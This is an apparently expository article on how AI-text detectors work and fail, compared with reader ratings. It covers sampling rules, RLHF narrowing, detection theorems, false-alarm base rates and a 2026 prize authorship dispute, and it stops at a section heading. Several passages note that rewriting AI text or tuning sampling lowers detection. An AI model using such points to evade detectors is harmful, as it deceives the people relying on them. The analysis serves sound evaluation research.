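# Statistical Detectability and Perceived Quality in the Oversight of AI Outputs

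## What does it mean for detectability and perceived quality to come apart?

An AI text detector is a program that estimates whether a language model or a person wrote a text. Readers judge how good the text seems. These two assessments often differ. A detector may distinguish AI text from human text nearly every time, while readers rate the two alike or prefer the AI version. This is a practical problem for an overseer, meaning a person, team or institution that decides whether to trust, use or reward an AI output. An overseer may receive both high reader ratings and a detector's warning for the same text, and has to work out what each is evidence of.

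In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing had just given its £10,000 award to "The Blue Fighter", a short story by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza. *Read the winning story of the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing* (Literary Hub, 2026) quotes Bola Mosuro, who chaired the judges, calling the story "gripping, moving and beautifully crafted". Days later, The Atlantic ran an article suggesting that it was AI-written. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that Pangram, a widely used detector, had flagged all of the story except a passage from another author's poem.

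Kundizeza denied using AI. The Caine Prize opened a review, interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and hired an independent forensic investigator to analyse the metadata of the drafts. The drafts were four Word documents, representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The prize said on its *Press* page that the review found no evidence of generative AI and that the award stands. The Atlantic defended its article, telling the reporter of NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) that Pangram had scored all 25 earlier winning stories as fully human. That is some evidence that Pangram rarely flags human writing, but it is weaker than it sounds, because a detector that wrongly flagged one human story in twenty would still pass 25 in a row more than a quarter of the time.

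### Origin, perceived quality and correctness

The quarrel over "The Blue Fighter" is about who or what wrote it. A text's origin and editing history are usually called its provenance, and the drafts, the timestamps and the Pangram score are all evidence about it. Mosuro's praise is evidence about perceived quality, which is how good a text seems to raters, the people who score or compare outputs, often under time limits. The praise could be entirely deserved no matter who or what wrote the story.

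Outputs also differ in correctness, meaning whether they are right by a standard that does not depend on the rater's impression, such as a test or a panel of experts with no time limit. Correctness hardly matters for a short story, but it is nearly all that matters for a leaflet on drug doses, and neither a detector's score nor a reader's admiration helps much in judging it. A dull leaflet written by a model can have every dose right when an elegant one written by a person has a decimal point in the wrong place.

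People easily confuse these questions. "It reads like AI" may be a guess about origin or a complaint about quality. "Even experts couldn't tell the difference" is a finding only about what experts noticed, though it seems to show that the text is sound.

### How a language model picks its words

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. A sampling rule picks one token and appends it, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. So a model, a prompt and a sampling rule together determine a probability distribution over texts, and each output is one draw from it.

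The plainest rule draws each token with exactly the probability that the model gave it. The trouble lies in the tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together hold a good deal of probability. Over a few hundred words the model is bound to draw some of them, and a few will make no sense where they land. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, define the usual remedies:

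- Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales. With T below 1, likely tokens gain at the expense of unlikely ones: probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5.
- Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens at each step and discards the rest.
- Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The set grows where the model is unsure and shrinks where one continuation dominates.

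All of them trade variety for safety. That trade is where detectability and perceived quality begin to separate.

### Ten good sentences

Suppose people answer a prompt by choosing with equal probability among ten good sentences, while a model always answers with the first. A fair coin decides whether a person or the model answers, and a classifier guesses which it was. The best possible classifier guesses "model" when it sees the first sentence and "person" otherwise. It is wrong only when the coin picks a person who chooses the first sentence, which has probability 1/2 × 1/10 = 0.05. The classifier is therefore right 95% of the time, even though the model always writes a good sentence that a person would also write.

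Careful reading would not have helped a rater here, because nothing is wrong with sentence one. Raters judge quality one text at a time, and no single output shows that the model never writes the other nine sentences. The classifier exploits that difference between the two distributions. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) makes the same argument for a set of any size. A judge who knows what people write, but not what the model is unable to write, does no better than chance against a model that writes only one sentence, exactly as against a perfect model.

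Total variation distance puts a number on the gap between two distributions p and q:

$$TV(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y) - q(y)|$$

The total variation distance (TV) runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no text in common. In the example, people write sentence one with probability 0.1 and the model writes it with probability 1, a difference of 0.9. The nine other sentences differ by 0.1 each, which adds another 0.9. The distance is half the total, or 0.9. When both sources are equally common, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach is (1 − TV)/2, which is again 0.05 here.

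One person in ten writes sentence one, and the classifier flags all of them. Only evidence from outside the text, such as drafts, could clear them.

The classifier makes fewer errors when it has more text. If each source writes n sentences independently this way, a person matches the model on all of them with probability 1 in 10ⁿ, so the error falls to 0.005 with two sentences and 0.0005 with three. Sentences in a real text are not independent, but the error still falls as the text gets longer. These numbers would be the same if the ten sentences were false.

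### One score for quality and diversity

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang turned this idea into a measure when language models were far weaker than they are now. In its ideal form, the measure, L*, is twice the error rate of the best possible classifier, or 1 minus the total variation distance. It is 1 for a model that matches human writing exactly and 0 for one whose output never overlaps with human writing. The ten-sentence model would score 0.1.

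Finding the best classifier looks hopeless, since the number of possible sentences is enormous. Their key result is that it needs just two numbers for each sentence y written in a context x: how probable the sentence is coming from people, and how probable it is coming from the model. The proof is one application of Bayes' rule. If either source is equally likely beforehand, the chance that a person wrote the sentence is

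$$\frac{p_{human}(y \mid x)}{p_{human}(y \mid x) + p_{model}(y \mid x)}$$

and the best guess is "person" whenever the human probability is the larger one. Grammar, vocabulary and tone matter only so far as they move those two numbers.

Anyone with full access to a model can compute the probability it assigns to a sentence, but the probability that a person would write that sentence has to be estimated. Hashimoto and colleagues did this by asking 20 crowdworkers to rate how typical each sentence was and averaging the ratings. In a check on Reddit comments, the average rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of a sentence's actual frequency. They then plotted each sentence by its average rating and its model probability (adjusted for length), and had a simple classifier guess from the 16 nearest neighbours whether a person or the model wrote it. Their score, HUSE (Human Unified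 with Statistical Evaluation), is twice the classifier's error rate.

HUSE splits into two parts. HUSE-Q, the quality part, is the same calculation using only the ratings. HUSE-D, the diversity part, is 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q. Any accuracy the classifier gains by using the model's probabilities as well as the ratings counts as a failure of diversity.

In the HUSE summarization test, the metric's two parts moved in opposite directions. A model wrote headlines for news stories, once at temperature 1.0 and once at 0.7. The lower temperature raised HUSE-Q, the quality part, from 0.58 to 0.92, which means that the error rate of a classifier given only the ratings rose from 29% to 46%, close to guessing. An evaluator who collected only ratings would have reported a large improvement. But when the classifier also had the model's probabilities, its error rate fell from about 27% to 13%. Overall HUSE therefore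 fell from 0.53 to 0.26, and HUSE-D fell from 0.95 to 0.34. The size of the drop in overall HUSE depends on the task. In chit-chat dialogue, HUSE-Q rose by a similar amount, from 0.56 to 0.92, but overall HUSE fell only from 0.56 to 0.49.

At one extreme, raters marked down a headline about a pair of vaccines that were "effective against go-it-alone study says", and anyone could spot the problem without statistics. At the other extreme is a story about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, firing their president and general manager. Raters found the human headline, "NFL's Bills shake up front office", exactly as typical as the model's. But at temperature 0.7 the model hardly ever uses "front office" to refer to those two jobs, so the classifier could tell that a person had probably written the human headline.

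HUSE can only overestimate how closely a model matches people. A low score therefore proves that a gap exists, but an overseer can't rule one out from a high score, because the two features may have missed it. HUSE-Q measures how hard it is to tell model and human sentences apart by their ratings, which is not quite the same as how good the sentences are. If raters consistently scored a model's sentences above human ones, HUSE-Q would fall because the ratings would separate the two. A headline can also sound typical and still misreport its story.

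### Cutting the tail of GPT-2

In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) compared how well people and a classifier could detect generated text. They generated passages with the largest version of GPT-2 then in common use for this work (774 million parameters, tiny by 2026 standards). They used three sampling methods: top-k with k = 40, nucleus sampling with p = 0.96, and untruncated sampling from the full distribution. They paired 250,000 passages from each method with 250,000 passages of web text like that in GPT-2's training data, so that a classifier could not succeed merely by detecting a different kind of website. They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model built for analysing text, on each set to label passages as human or machine.

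The researchers first tested crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, whose accuracy was around 50%, no better than chance. They then tested university students, who did better after the researchers had walked them through ten examples as a group. Each student saw 16 tokens of a passage and guessed, then saw twice as much and guessed again, up to 192 tokens. The table gives accuracy at 192 tokens. The middle column is for a much cruder classifier that only counts how often each token occurs and ignores their order.

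| Sampling method | Fine-tuned BERT | Token counts only | Trained students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k (k = 40) | 88% | 79% | 64% |
| Nucleus (p = 0.96) | 81% | 60% | 77% |
| Untruncated | 79% | 59% | 71% |

The text that people found hardest to identify as machine-generated was the easiest for the classifier to identify. People notice blunders: a word that does not belong, a contradiction, a claim that Atlanta is the information hub of the nation's capital. Blunders tend to start with an unlikely token, so forbidding unlikely tokens, as top-k does, removes most of the clues readers rely on. But it also changes the word frequencies. At the first step of generation, top-k put 80% of its probability on the 500 most common tokens, while human text and the other two methods needed at least 1,100 to cover the same share. Readers don't track these frequencies, but a classifier relies mostly on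 them. The middle column shows that word counts alone work well for detecting top-k text and poorly for the other methods.

Students did slightly better on nucleus text than on untruncated text, which does not quite fit the pattern because nucleus sampling removes some of the tail. With 50 machine passages per method and at most three raters on each, the difference is weak evidence, and Ippolito and colleagues treat the two methods as equally hard for people. Skill also varied a lot between raters. The best reached 85% accuracy or more, while two raters picked at random agreed on only 59% of passages.

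The classifiers also worked on a narrower range of text than you would expect from their scores. The one trained on top-k text had 44% accuracy on untruncated text, which is below chance. It had learned to detect traces of one sampling rule rather than machine-written text in general.

*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured the missing tail in texts written by people. It checked whether a model with a given cutoff could have produced each token the writer chose. The model usually could, because the median human choice ranks first or second on its list. But writers occasionally choose tokens much further down, so the average rank is between 50 and 155. Across five open models, a top-k cutoff of 10 excludes about 18% of human choices, and a cutoff of 50 excludes about 8%. In a separate test on GPT-2 models, a cutoff of 10 excluded 42% of the content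 words people chose, compared with 12% of function words such as "the" and "of". Readers have no reason to object when a more expected noun replaces the one the writer chose.

### Training on approval

Like sampling, training on people's ratings can narrow what a model writes, and the raters themselves help cause the narrowing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (Xu and Zubiaga, 2025) describes the three stages it usually has. Developers first fine-tune a model on example answers. Next they train a reward model on pairs of outputs with a recorded preference, so that it scores the preferred output higher and can stand in for human raters. Finally they adjust the language model to earn high scores, minus a penalty for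 drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

The reward model scores one output at a time, so it doesn't reward variety. Only the drift penalty preserves it. In the ten-sentence example, suppose the fine-tuned model writes each sentence equally often, but the reward model scores the first sentence half a point higher than the others. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the model that maximises the training objective writes the first sentence about 94% of the time. Training has turned a small preference among good answers into a nearly fixed choice, which a detector can use.

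Xu and Zubiaga looked for this effect in Llama-7B, a small model from 2023. On 805 instructions, a simulated judge preferred the model's answers to those of a stronger reference model 1.14% of the time before fine-tuning, 9.44% after fine-tuning, and 20.62% after RLHF. The outputs also became easier for the detector Fast-DetectGPT to identify. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human one, rose from 0.68 to 0.80 to 0.91. The share of distinct word sequences in the outputs fell from 0.42 to 0.18.

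This result is only suggestive, because the answers also grew longer with each stage, and detectors do better on any longer text. The human texts were expert answers to biomedical questions, while the models answered general ones, so some of the separation may come from the subject. On a second task, which used Stack Exchange questions and answers with code mixed in, the same detector's score fell from 0.91 to 0.84 after RLHF. Training on approval can make text easier to detect, but does not always do so.

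Whether current models behave like the one that always writes sentence one is disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat themselves on open-ended prompts and that different models resemble one another. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the earlier paper compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, when any two answers to the same prompt will be somewhat alike. Between 20% and 32% of same-prompt pairs that expressed different ideas passed the earlier paper's threshold for convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the objection reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. The 2026 paper leaves open whether the hivemind is real, and also found that prompting alone reliably raises measured diversity.

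Human writing is a better baseline. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares models' answers with people's and finds that the models' answers cluster more tightly in every language it covers. Switching to a different model recovers some variety, but answers from most pairs of models are still more alike than answers from two people. This difference is much milder than ten sentences against one, but it is still the kind of difference that a detector can add up over a long text and that a reader of any one answer will not see.

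Detectability is not a reliable guide to how good readers will think a text is. Garcés Arias and colleagues compared 300 human quality ratings with a detector's estimates and found almost no relation, with a rank correlation of 0.097. Beam search, which searches for the most probable continuation overall, produced the most detectable text and the lowest-rated, at 2.00 on a five-point scale. Contrastive search, which penalises repetition, had some settings whose output the detector could barely distinguish from human writing, but the method's texts averaged only 2.30, compared with 3.26 for human texts. A developer who adjusted the sampling until a detector stopped flagging the output could easily produce text that readers still find much worse than human writing.

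## How do detectors work, and how often are they wrong?

Most detectors use only the words of a text. Some measure how predictable those words are to a language model, and others are classifiers trained on many examples of human and AI writing. By late 2026 it has also become practical to ask a general model, such as Claude or Gemini, whether a human or an AI wrote the text. Each method scores the text, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. The false-alarm rate is the share of human-written texts that score above the threshold.

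### Scoring predictability

A language model can also assign probabilities to the tokens of a text that it did not write, and the detector combines them into one number. The most common is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{-1/n}$$

If the probabilities alternate between 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, so the model was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Generated text tends to have low perplexity because training and sampling rules both favour likely tokens. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early tool called GLTR helped readers spot generated text by showing them how predictable each word was.

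But people write predictable text too. Contracts are full of stock phrases, and a famous speech is highly predictable to a model that has memorised it. DetectGPT (2023) partly avoids this problem by making many small changes to a text and checking how each one affects its probability under the suspected model. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) explains that a model's own output tends to sit near a peak of its log probability, so most changes make it less likely. A person's wording has no particular reason to sit at a peak, so some changes will make it more likely. Newer methods such as Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT (the detector in Xu and Zubiaga's experiment) compare a text's likelihood under different language models.

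These methods need no training examples, but they do need a model whose probabilities resemble those of the model that wrote the text, and companies keep the weights of their strongest models private. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) tested Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT on passages written by leading commercial models for mathematical papers. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, neither detector caught more than 1.3% of the proofs or of the ordinary prose.

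### Learning from pairs

A trained classifier does much better on the same material. Huang and colleagues' main detector works from images of pages, but they also built one for text, and its construction is typical:

1. They took passages from papers posted between 2019 and 2021 and never revised since, so that ChatGPT could not have touched them.
2. They cut each passage out of its paper, gave the rest of the paper to one of 15 models, and asked for the missing passage in the same style.
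3. They split the passages into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and fine-tuned an existing language model to estimate the probability that a window is AI-written.
4. To score a new passage, they averaged the estimates for its windows.
5. To set the threshold, they scored about 350,000 other human passages and chose a value that only the required share of them exceeded.

The pairing in step 2 matters because a classifier will use any difference that separates the human texts from the AI texts. If the human texts were about topology and the AI texts about cooking, it could score perfectly by learning to recognise cooking. Step 5 sets the false-alarm rate, which is not guaranteed to hold for texts unlike those in the calibration pool.

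Pangram, the detector in the Caine Prize dispute, is a commercial classifier of this kind. For documents of more than 400 words, it classifies overlapping windows of text and combines the results, as *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Users often turn the window labels into a percentage. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), for example, defines a book's AI share as the percentage of its windows that Pangram did not label human-written. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that such a figure is a detector's output, and that nobody has independently established that a model wrote that proportion of the text.

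### Asking a general model

In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Granta, the magazine that had published the story, investigated by asking Claude, and people mocked it. The author was later cleared of misconduct. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) think that asking a frontier model became a workable way to check a text just a few months later.

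One detection method is to prompt a language model with a single document and no tools or reference texts. The model has to list its main observations, each with a quotation and a reason, weigh them, and then estimate what share of the prose and what share of the ideas came from AI. A text counts as AI if the estimated share is 0.5 or more. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy on the prose question rose from 55% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the cheaper strong models, costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram at its standard price.

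Unlike Pangram, a general model also gives reasons, which is attractive to anyone who has to justify a decision, but those reasons may not be what produced the verdict. Claude Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date from before language models as proof that a text was human. Desai and colleagues replaced every year with "2026" in 190 dated documents, and at most four of its verdicts changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice. So the dates probably had very little effect on its verdicts, even when its explanations cited them.

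### Why longer texts are easier

In 2023 there was a dispute about whether any of this could keep working. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on every possible detector, using the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text:

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

AUROC is the ranking score from Xu and Zubiaga's experiment, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The formula follows from the definition of TV, which is the largest possible gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. The texts above a detector's threshold are one such set, so if the detector's false-alarm rate is x, its catch rate (the share of AI texts it catches) is at most x + TV, and it can't exceed 1. AUROC is the area under the curve of catch rate against false-alarm rate,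 so it is at most the area under this limit, which is the right-hand side of the formula.

At a TV of 0.1, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.595, and at a TV of 0.5, at most 0.875. Catching 90% of AI texts with 1% false alarms requires a TV of at least 0.89. Even the best possible detector can fall short of these limits. For the model that always writes the first of ten sentences, TV is 0.9 and the formula allows an AUROC of up to 0.995, but the best possible detector gets 0.95 because it can't distinguish the model from a person who chose the same sentence.

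The theorem is sound, but it predicts the end of detection only if better models bring TV down, which Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge is an assumption. They supported it with experiments on small networks trained on artificial text, where they could compute TV exactly, and on four sizes of GPT-2, where they first had to collapse the vocabulary into five groups of tokens. In both experiments, the larger models were closer to the text they imitated. But developers also train modern assistants to write what people approve of, and this additional training made text easier to detect in one of the two tasks that Xu and Zubiaga studied.

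Chakraborty and colleagues replied that a detector often has more than one sample to work with. Suppose that 45% of human sentences and 55% of a model's sentences contain a comma, and that they differ in no other way. TV is 0.1, and a guess from one sentence is right 55% of the time. With 100 independent sentences, a detector that counts commas is right about 84% of the time, and with 400 it is right about 98% of the time. In general, the TV between collections of n independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. If δ is the TV for one sample and ε is the AUROC you want, the number of samples you need grows like

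$$\frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

so halving the distance quadruples the text required. Only two identical distributions would make detection impossible at every length.

Consistent with this, a simple classifier's AUROC in their experiments rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages from the same source instead of one. Even very short texts contain some signal. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models write one-sentence replies to social media posts. Trained classifiers still picked out the AI replies with 70–80% accuracy after the researchers had tried hard to make them sound human.

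The two theorems are compatible because the limit applies to whatever text the detector receives, and TV is larger for longer texts. The remaining dispute is whether an overseer can get enough text. A platform checking a suspicious account may have hundreds of posts, while a teacher may have one short essay. Sentences in an essay also depend on each other, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that this raises the amount of text needed.

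There is a further problem, which I think matters more for accusations against individuals than for surveys.

The calculation treats each sample as an independent draw from human writing in general, but ten essays by one student are all drawn from that student's writing. If the student writes the way the model does, nine more essays will repeat the false alarm and make it seem more credible.

### Error rates in late 2026

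Desai and colleagues' preprint, dated 1 December 2026, has the most recent figures. It covers 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including news, fiction, student essays and peer reviews. The table shows how some of the systems judged who wrote the prose. ProseLens is an open classifier from some of the same researchers, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a cheap model with public weights.

| System | Fully AI texts caught | False alarms on English human texts | AI prose with human ideas caught |
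|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 0.10% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 0.10% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 0.01% | 81.3% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0.00% | not scored |
| ProseLens | 93.9% | 0.03% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 2.15% | 62.5% |

The false-alarm column is based on 9,687 human texts, of which Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one and Pangram none. Zero errors in a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%. A detector that catches 97% of AI texts at a false-alarm rate of 0.01% implies a total variation distance (TV) of about 0.97 or more between these two collections. Better models may have narrowed this distance, but they have not closed it for ordinary output at ordinary lengths.

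Bradley Emi, a co-author of the paper, works for Pangram Labs, which sells Pangram. The company has an interest in the reported zero, although the paper's main result, that general models now match Pangram, does not help sell it. The human texts were also cleaner than what an overseer usually receives, because the researchers left out non-English documents and web pages with suspected machine translation or AI-written additions. On 812 news articles published after the models' release, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of those that Pangram had labelled human, but nobody can check whether these were mistakes.

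Other work supports the low rate for Pangram, though not for detectors in general. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period when there should have been almost no AI text. Pangram flagged two pages, while an open detector flagged 1,593.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, August 2025) compared three commercial detectors and one open one on 1,992 passages, with AI versions from four models of the time. Jabarian and Imas declared no conflict of interest. Every detector can reduce its false alarms by raising its threshold, but it then misses more AI text, so comparing detectors at the thresholds their makers chose is not very informative. Jabarian and Imas instead propose that the overseer first set a cap on false alarms, then adjust each detector's threshold to meet it and compare how much AI text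 each one still catches. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram met the cap without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. It also performed fairly well on passages of under 50 words, for which the other two commercial detectors were unsuitable.

### How many flags are right

A detector's false-alarm rate is the chance that it will flag a text that a person wrote. An overseer looking at a flagged text needs the reverse, the chance that a person wrote it. That depends on the base rate, the share of AI-written texts among all the texts being checked.

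If 10% of 10,000 texts are AI-written, a detector that catches 97% of AI texts flags 970 of the 1,000. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 90 of the 9,000 human texts, so 970 of its 1,060 flags are right. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller share of AI texts and a lower false-alarm rate.

| AI share of texts | False-alarm rate | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Flags that are right |
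|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 970 | 90 | 92% |
| 1% | 1% | 97 | 99 | 49% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 970 | about 1 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 97 | about 1 | 99% |

Suppose a detector catches nearly all AI text but also flags 1% of human text. If 1% of the texts it checks are AI-written, about half of its flags will be wrong, even though it is right about 99% of the time overall. Both percentages are realistic. Turnitin, which many universities use, puts its false-alarm rate for whole documents below 1%, according to Pudasaini and colleagues. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* used the detector Pangram and found AI-written passages in only 105 of 32,516 reports by financial analysts from 2023 and 2024, or 0.3%. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would have flagged more than 300 human-written reports, about three times as many as Pangram flagged in total.

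At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the problem nearly disappears. Even if Pangram's true rate were 0.03%, 97% of flags would be right when one text in a hundred is AI-written. But this calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate measured on a benchmark holds for the texts being checked, and that errors are equally likely for all writers. The following cases give reason to doubt both assumptions.

### Human writing that a model has edited

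Many texts have more than one author, and definitions of AI prose differ on how to classify them. Desai and colleagues count any human text that a model has edited as AI prose, although the lightest edits in their data change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text "AI-assisted" only when the editing exceeds a threshold. Because these definitions conflict, the researchers did not score Pangram on the edited texts. The best general models classified 81–83% of the edited texts as AI prose, well below their rate for fully AI texts, but some of the texts they "missed" are ones most people would call human.

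The opposite complaint is more common. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 642 published abstracts from four academic fields to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 38% and 49% of the same two groups. The researchers see this as punishing permitted help, but whether the help is permitted depends on the rules in force. Their prompt asked for a rewrite that sounded more human, which goes well beyond fixing grammar. Lighter help can also set off a detector. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of a set of student essays to which a model had made only minor corrections.

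Changing the threshold does not help much. When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, Pangram still flagged about 80% of the recent rewritten abstracts. Rewriting an AI text can also make a detector less likely to catch it.

The unedited abstracts are harder to interpret because, without drafts or other records, there is no way to tell which recent flags are errors. Neither detector flagged any abstracts from 2013–2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023–2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Pangram's share was 26.6% in theology and 2.1% in chemistry. Karr and colleagues note that higher scores correlate with long words and academic vocabulary, and suggest that a uniform policy might treat some fields unfairly. However, Pangram flagged none of the 74 older abstracts from theology or the 78 from political science, which is evidence against attributing the recent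 flags to the style of the field. Greater use of AI in those fields is at least as good an explanation.

### Ideas and wording

In August 2026, the detector Pangram flagged a Wall Street Journal opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-written. "Of course I used AI," Druckenmiller replied. The editor defended the piece, saying the argument was Druckenmiller's own. Pangram's result could be correct about the wording without showing whose argument it was.

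Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens to estimate whether a text's ideas, such as its claims, events and organisation, came from a human or an AI. A language model first reduces each document to an outline, in which every item has a role, such as "evaluation", and a short description of the content. For training, the researchers also paraphrase the outline to remove wording left over from the document. A classifier then learns to predict from the outline whether Pangram labelled the original document human or AI. The researchers assume that the ideas and the words in these documents came from the same source. As a control, they trained ProseLens on the same documents and labels, using the full text instead of the outlines.

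IdeaLens was tested on documents that models wrote from increasingly detailed human plans. When the prompt gave only a topic, IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the documents. When the prompt gave a full outline of a human document, IdeaLens flagged only 6.8%, while Pangram 4 still flagged 92.4%. When AI plans replaced the human ones, IdeaLens flagged more than 96% at every level of detail, so longer prompts alone don't explain the drop.

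For the reverse case, 17 computer scientists wrote 50 stories in their own words from outlines of AI stories. IdeaLens flagged 68% of them and Pangram 8%. In a later test by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 identified AI ideas in 98% of the same stories. If the question is who wrote the words, Pangram's four flags are false alarms, and four in 50 is far above its usual false-alarm rate. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people who write from an AI plan may face a higher risk of false accusation than the benchmarks imply. IdeaLens is also limited because it was trained on Pangram's labels and the assumption behind them. It predicts whether a person's ideas resemble an AI's, but has no record of how the person came up with them.

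### Unfamiliar material

Pudasaini and colleagues trained classifiers on 30 measurable features of language, such as vocabulary range and readability. On one benchmark, the classifiers reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed AI texts and false alarms) of 0.97 out of 1. They did much worse on other kinds of text and on text from models absent from the training data, and the features that mattered most varied by benchmark. Ippolito and colleagues saw the same failure when they tested a classifier on text generated with a different sampling rule from the one used in its training data. These feature-based classifiers are simpler than Pangram, so the result doesn't show that the best detectors fail as badly.

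Detectors can fail on mathematics, though. Huang and colleagues tested Pangram 4 on proofs written by leading models, and it caught 36% of them from the LaTeX source (the code mathematicians use to typeset papers) and 32% from text extracted from the finished PDF. Pangram's own evaluation had excluded mathematical prompts. Much of the shortfall came from the default threshold. When Huang and colleagues reset it for a 0.1% false-alarm rate on this material, Pangram caught 88% and 66% using the same scores. Their own classifiers, trained on proofs, caught 94% from the source and 88% from the text. The proofs therefore contained detectable traces of AI authorship, but an overseer who relied on Pangram's default labels would have concluded that humans wrote most of them.

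Detection rates also vary with language. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 caught 71% of the non-English AI texts in a multilingual benchmark, and the open detector caught 36%. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* notes that AI translations are outside Pangram 4.1's intended scope.

### Writers using a second language

In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported that the detectors of the time were biased against non-native English writers. A likely reason is the detectors' use of predictability scores. Someone with a smaller English vocabulary tends to choose more common words, which lowers perplexity even when the writer hasn't used AI.

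Later evidence is more favorable, at least for the strongest detectors. Desai and colleagues' human texts include 657 essays by English learners, and Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the English texts in the false-alarm test. With only 657 essays, the true false-alarm rate for English learners could still be as high as about 0.5%, compared with an upper limit of 0.03% for all the English texts together. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* also describes the May 2026 version of Pangram as having fewer false alarms on non-native writing than earlier versions. These results don't rule out higher false-alarm rates in weaker or older detectors, which schools may still be using.

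Second-language writers may now face more risk from prose edited by a model. They have good reasons to use one for translation or polishing, and a detector can flag the result even when every idea is theirs. Karr and colleagues raise this concern but did not test translated texts or compare groups of writers, so the size of the risk is unknown.

### What a score does not measure

Detectors learn from labels that record who wrote each text, not whether the text is correct, so fixing a misplaced decimal point in a leaflet on drug doses should hardly change the leaflet's score.

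Huang and colleagues' analysis ruled out the possibility that AI proofs are detectable because they contain more mistakes, so detecting that a proof is AI-written is not a sign that the proof fails. IdeaLens uses features more closely related to content than other detectors do. It rates ideas as more AI-like when they cite numbers without the context needed to check them or claim more than their evidence supports, and as more human when they name specific sources that a reader could look up. These features would also matter to a careful editor, but they concern how easily someone could check a claim. A named source may still contradict the sentence that cites it, and IdeaLens does not check whether it does.

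## Which readers can tell, and which writing do they prefer?

A reader may be good at telling who wrote a text but bad at judging its quality, or the reverse. Readers in the studies below were not told which texts came from a model, because naming the author changes how people rate a text.

### Ordinary readers

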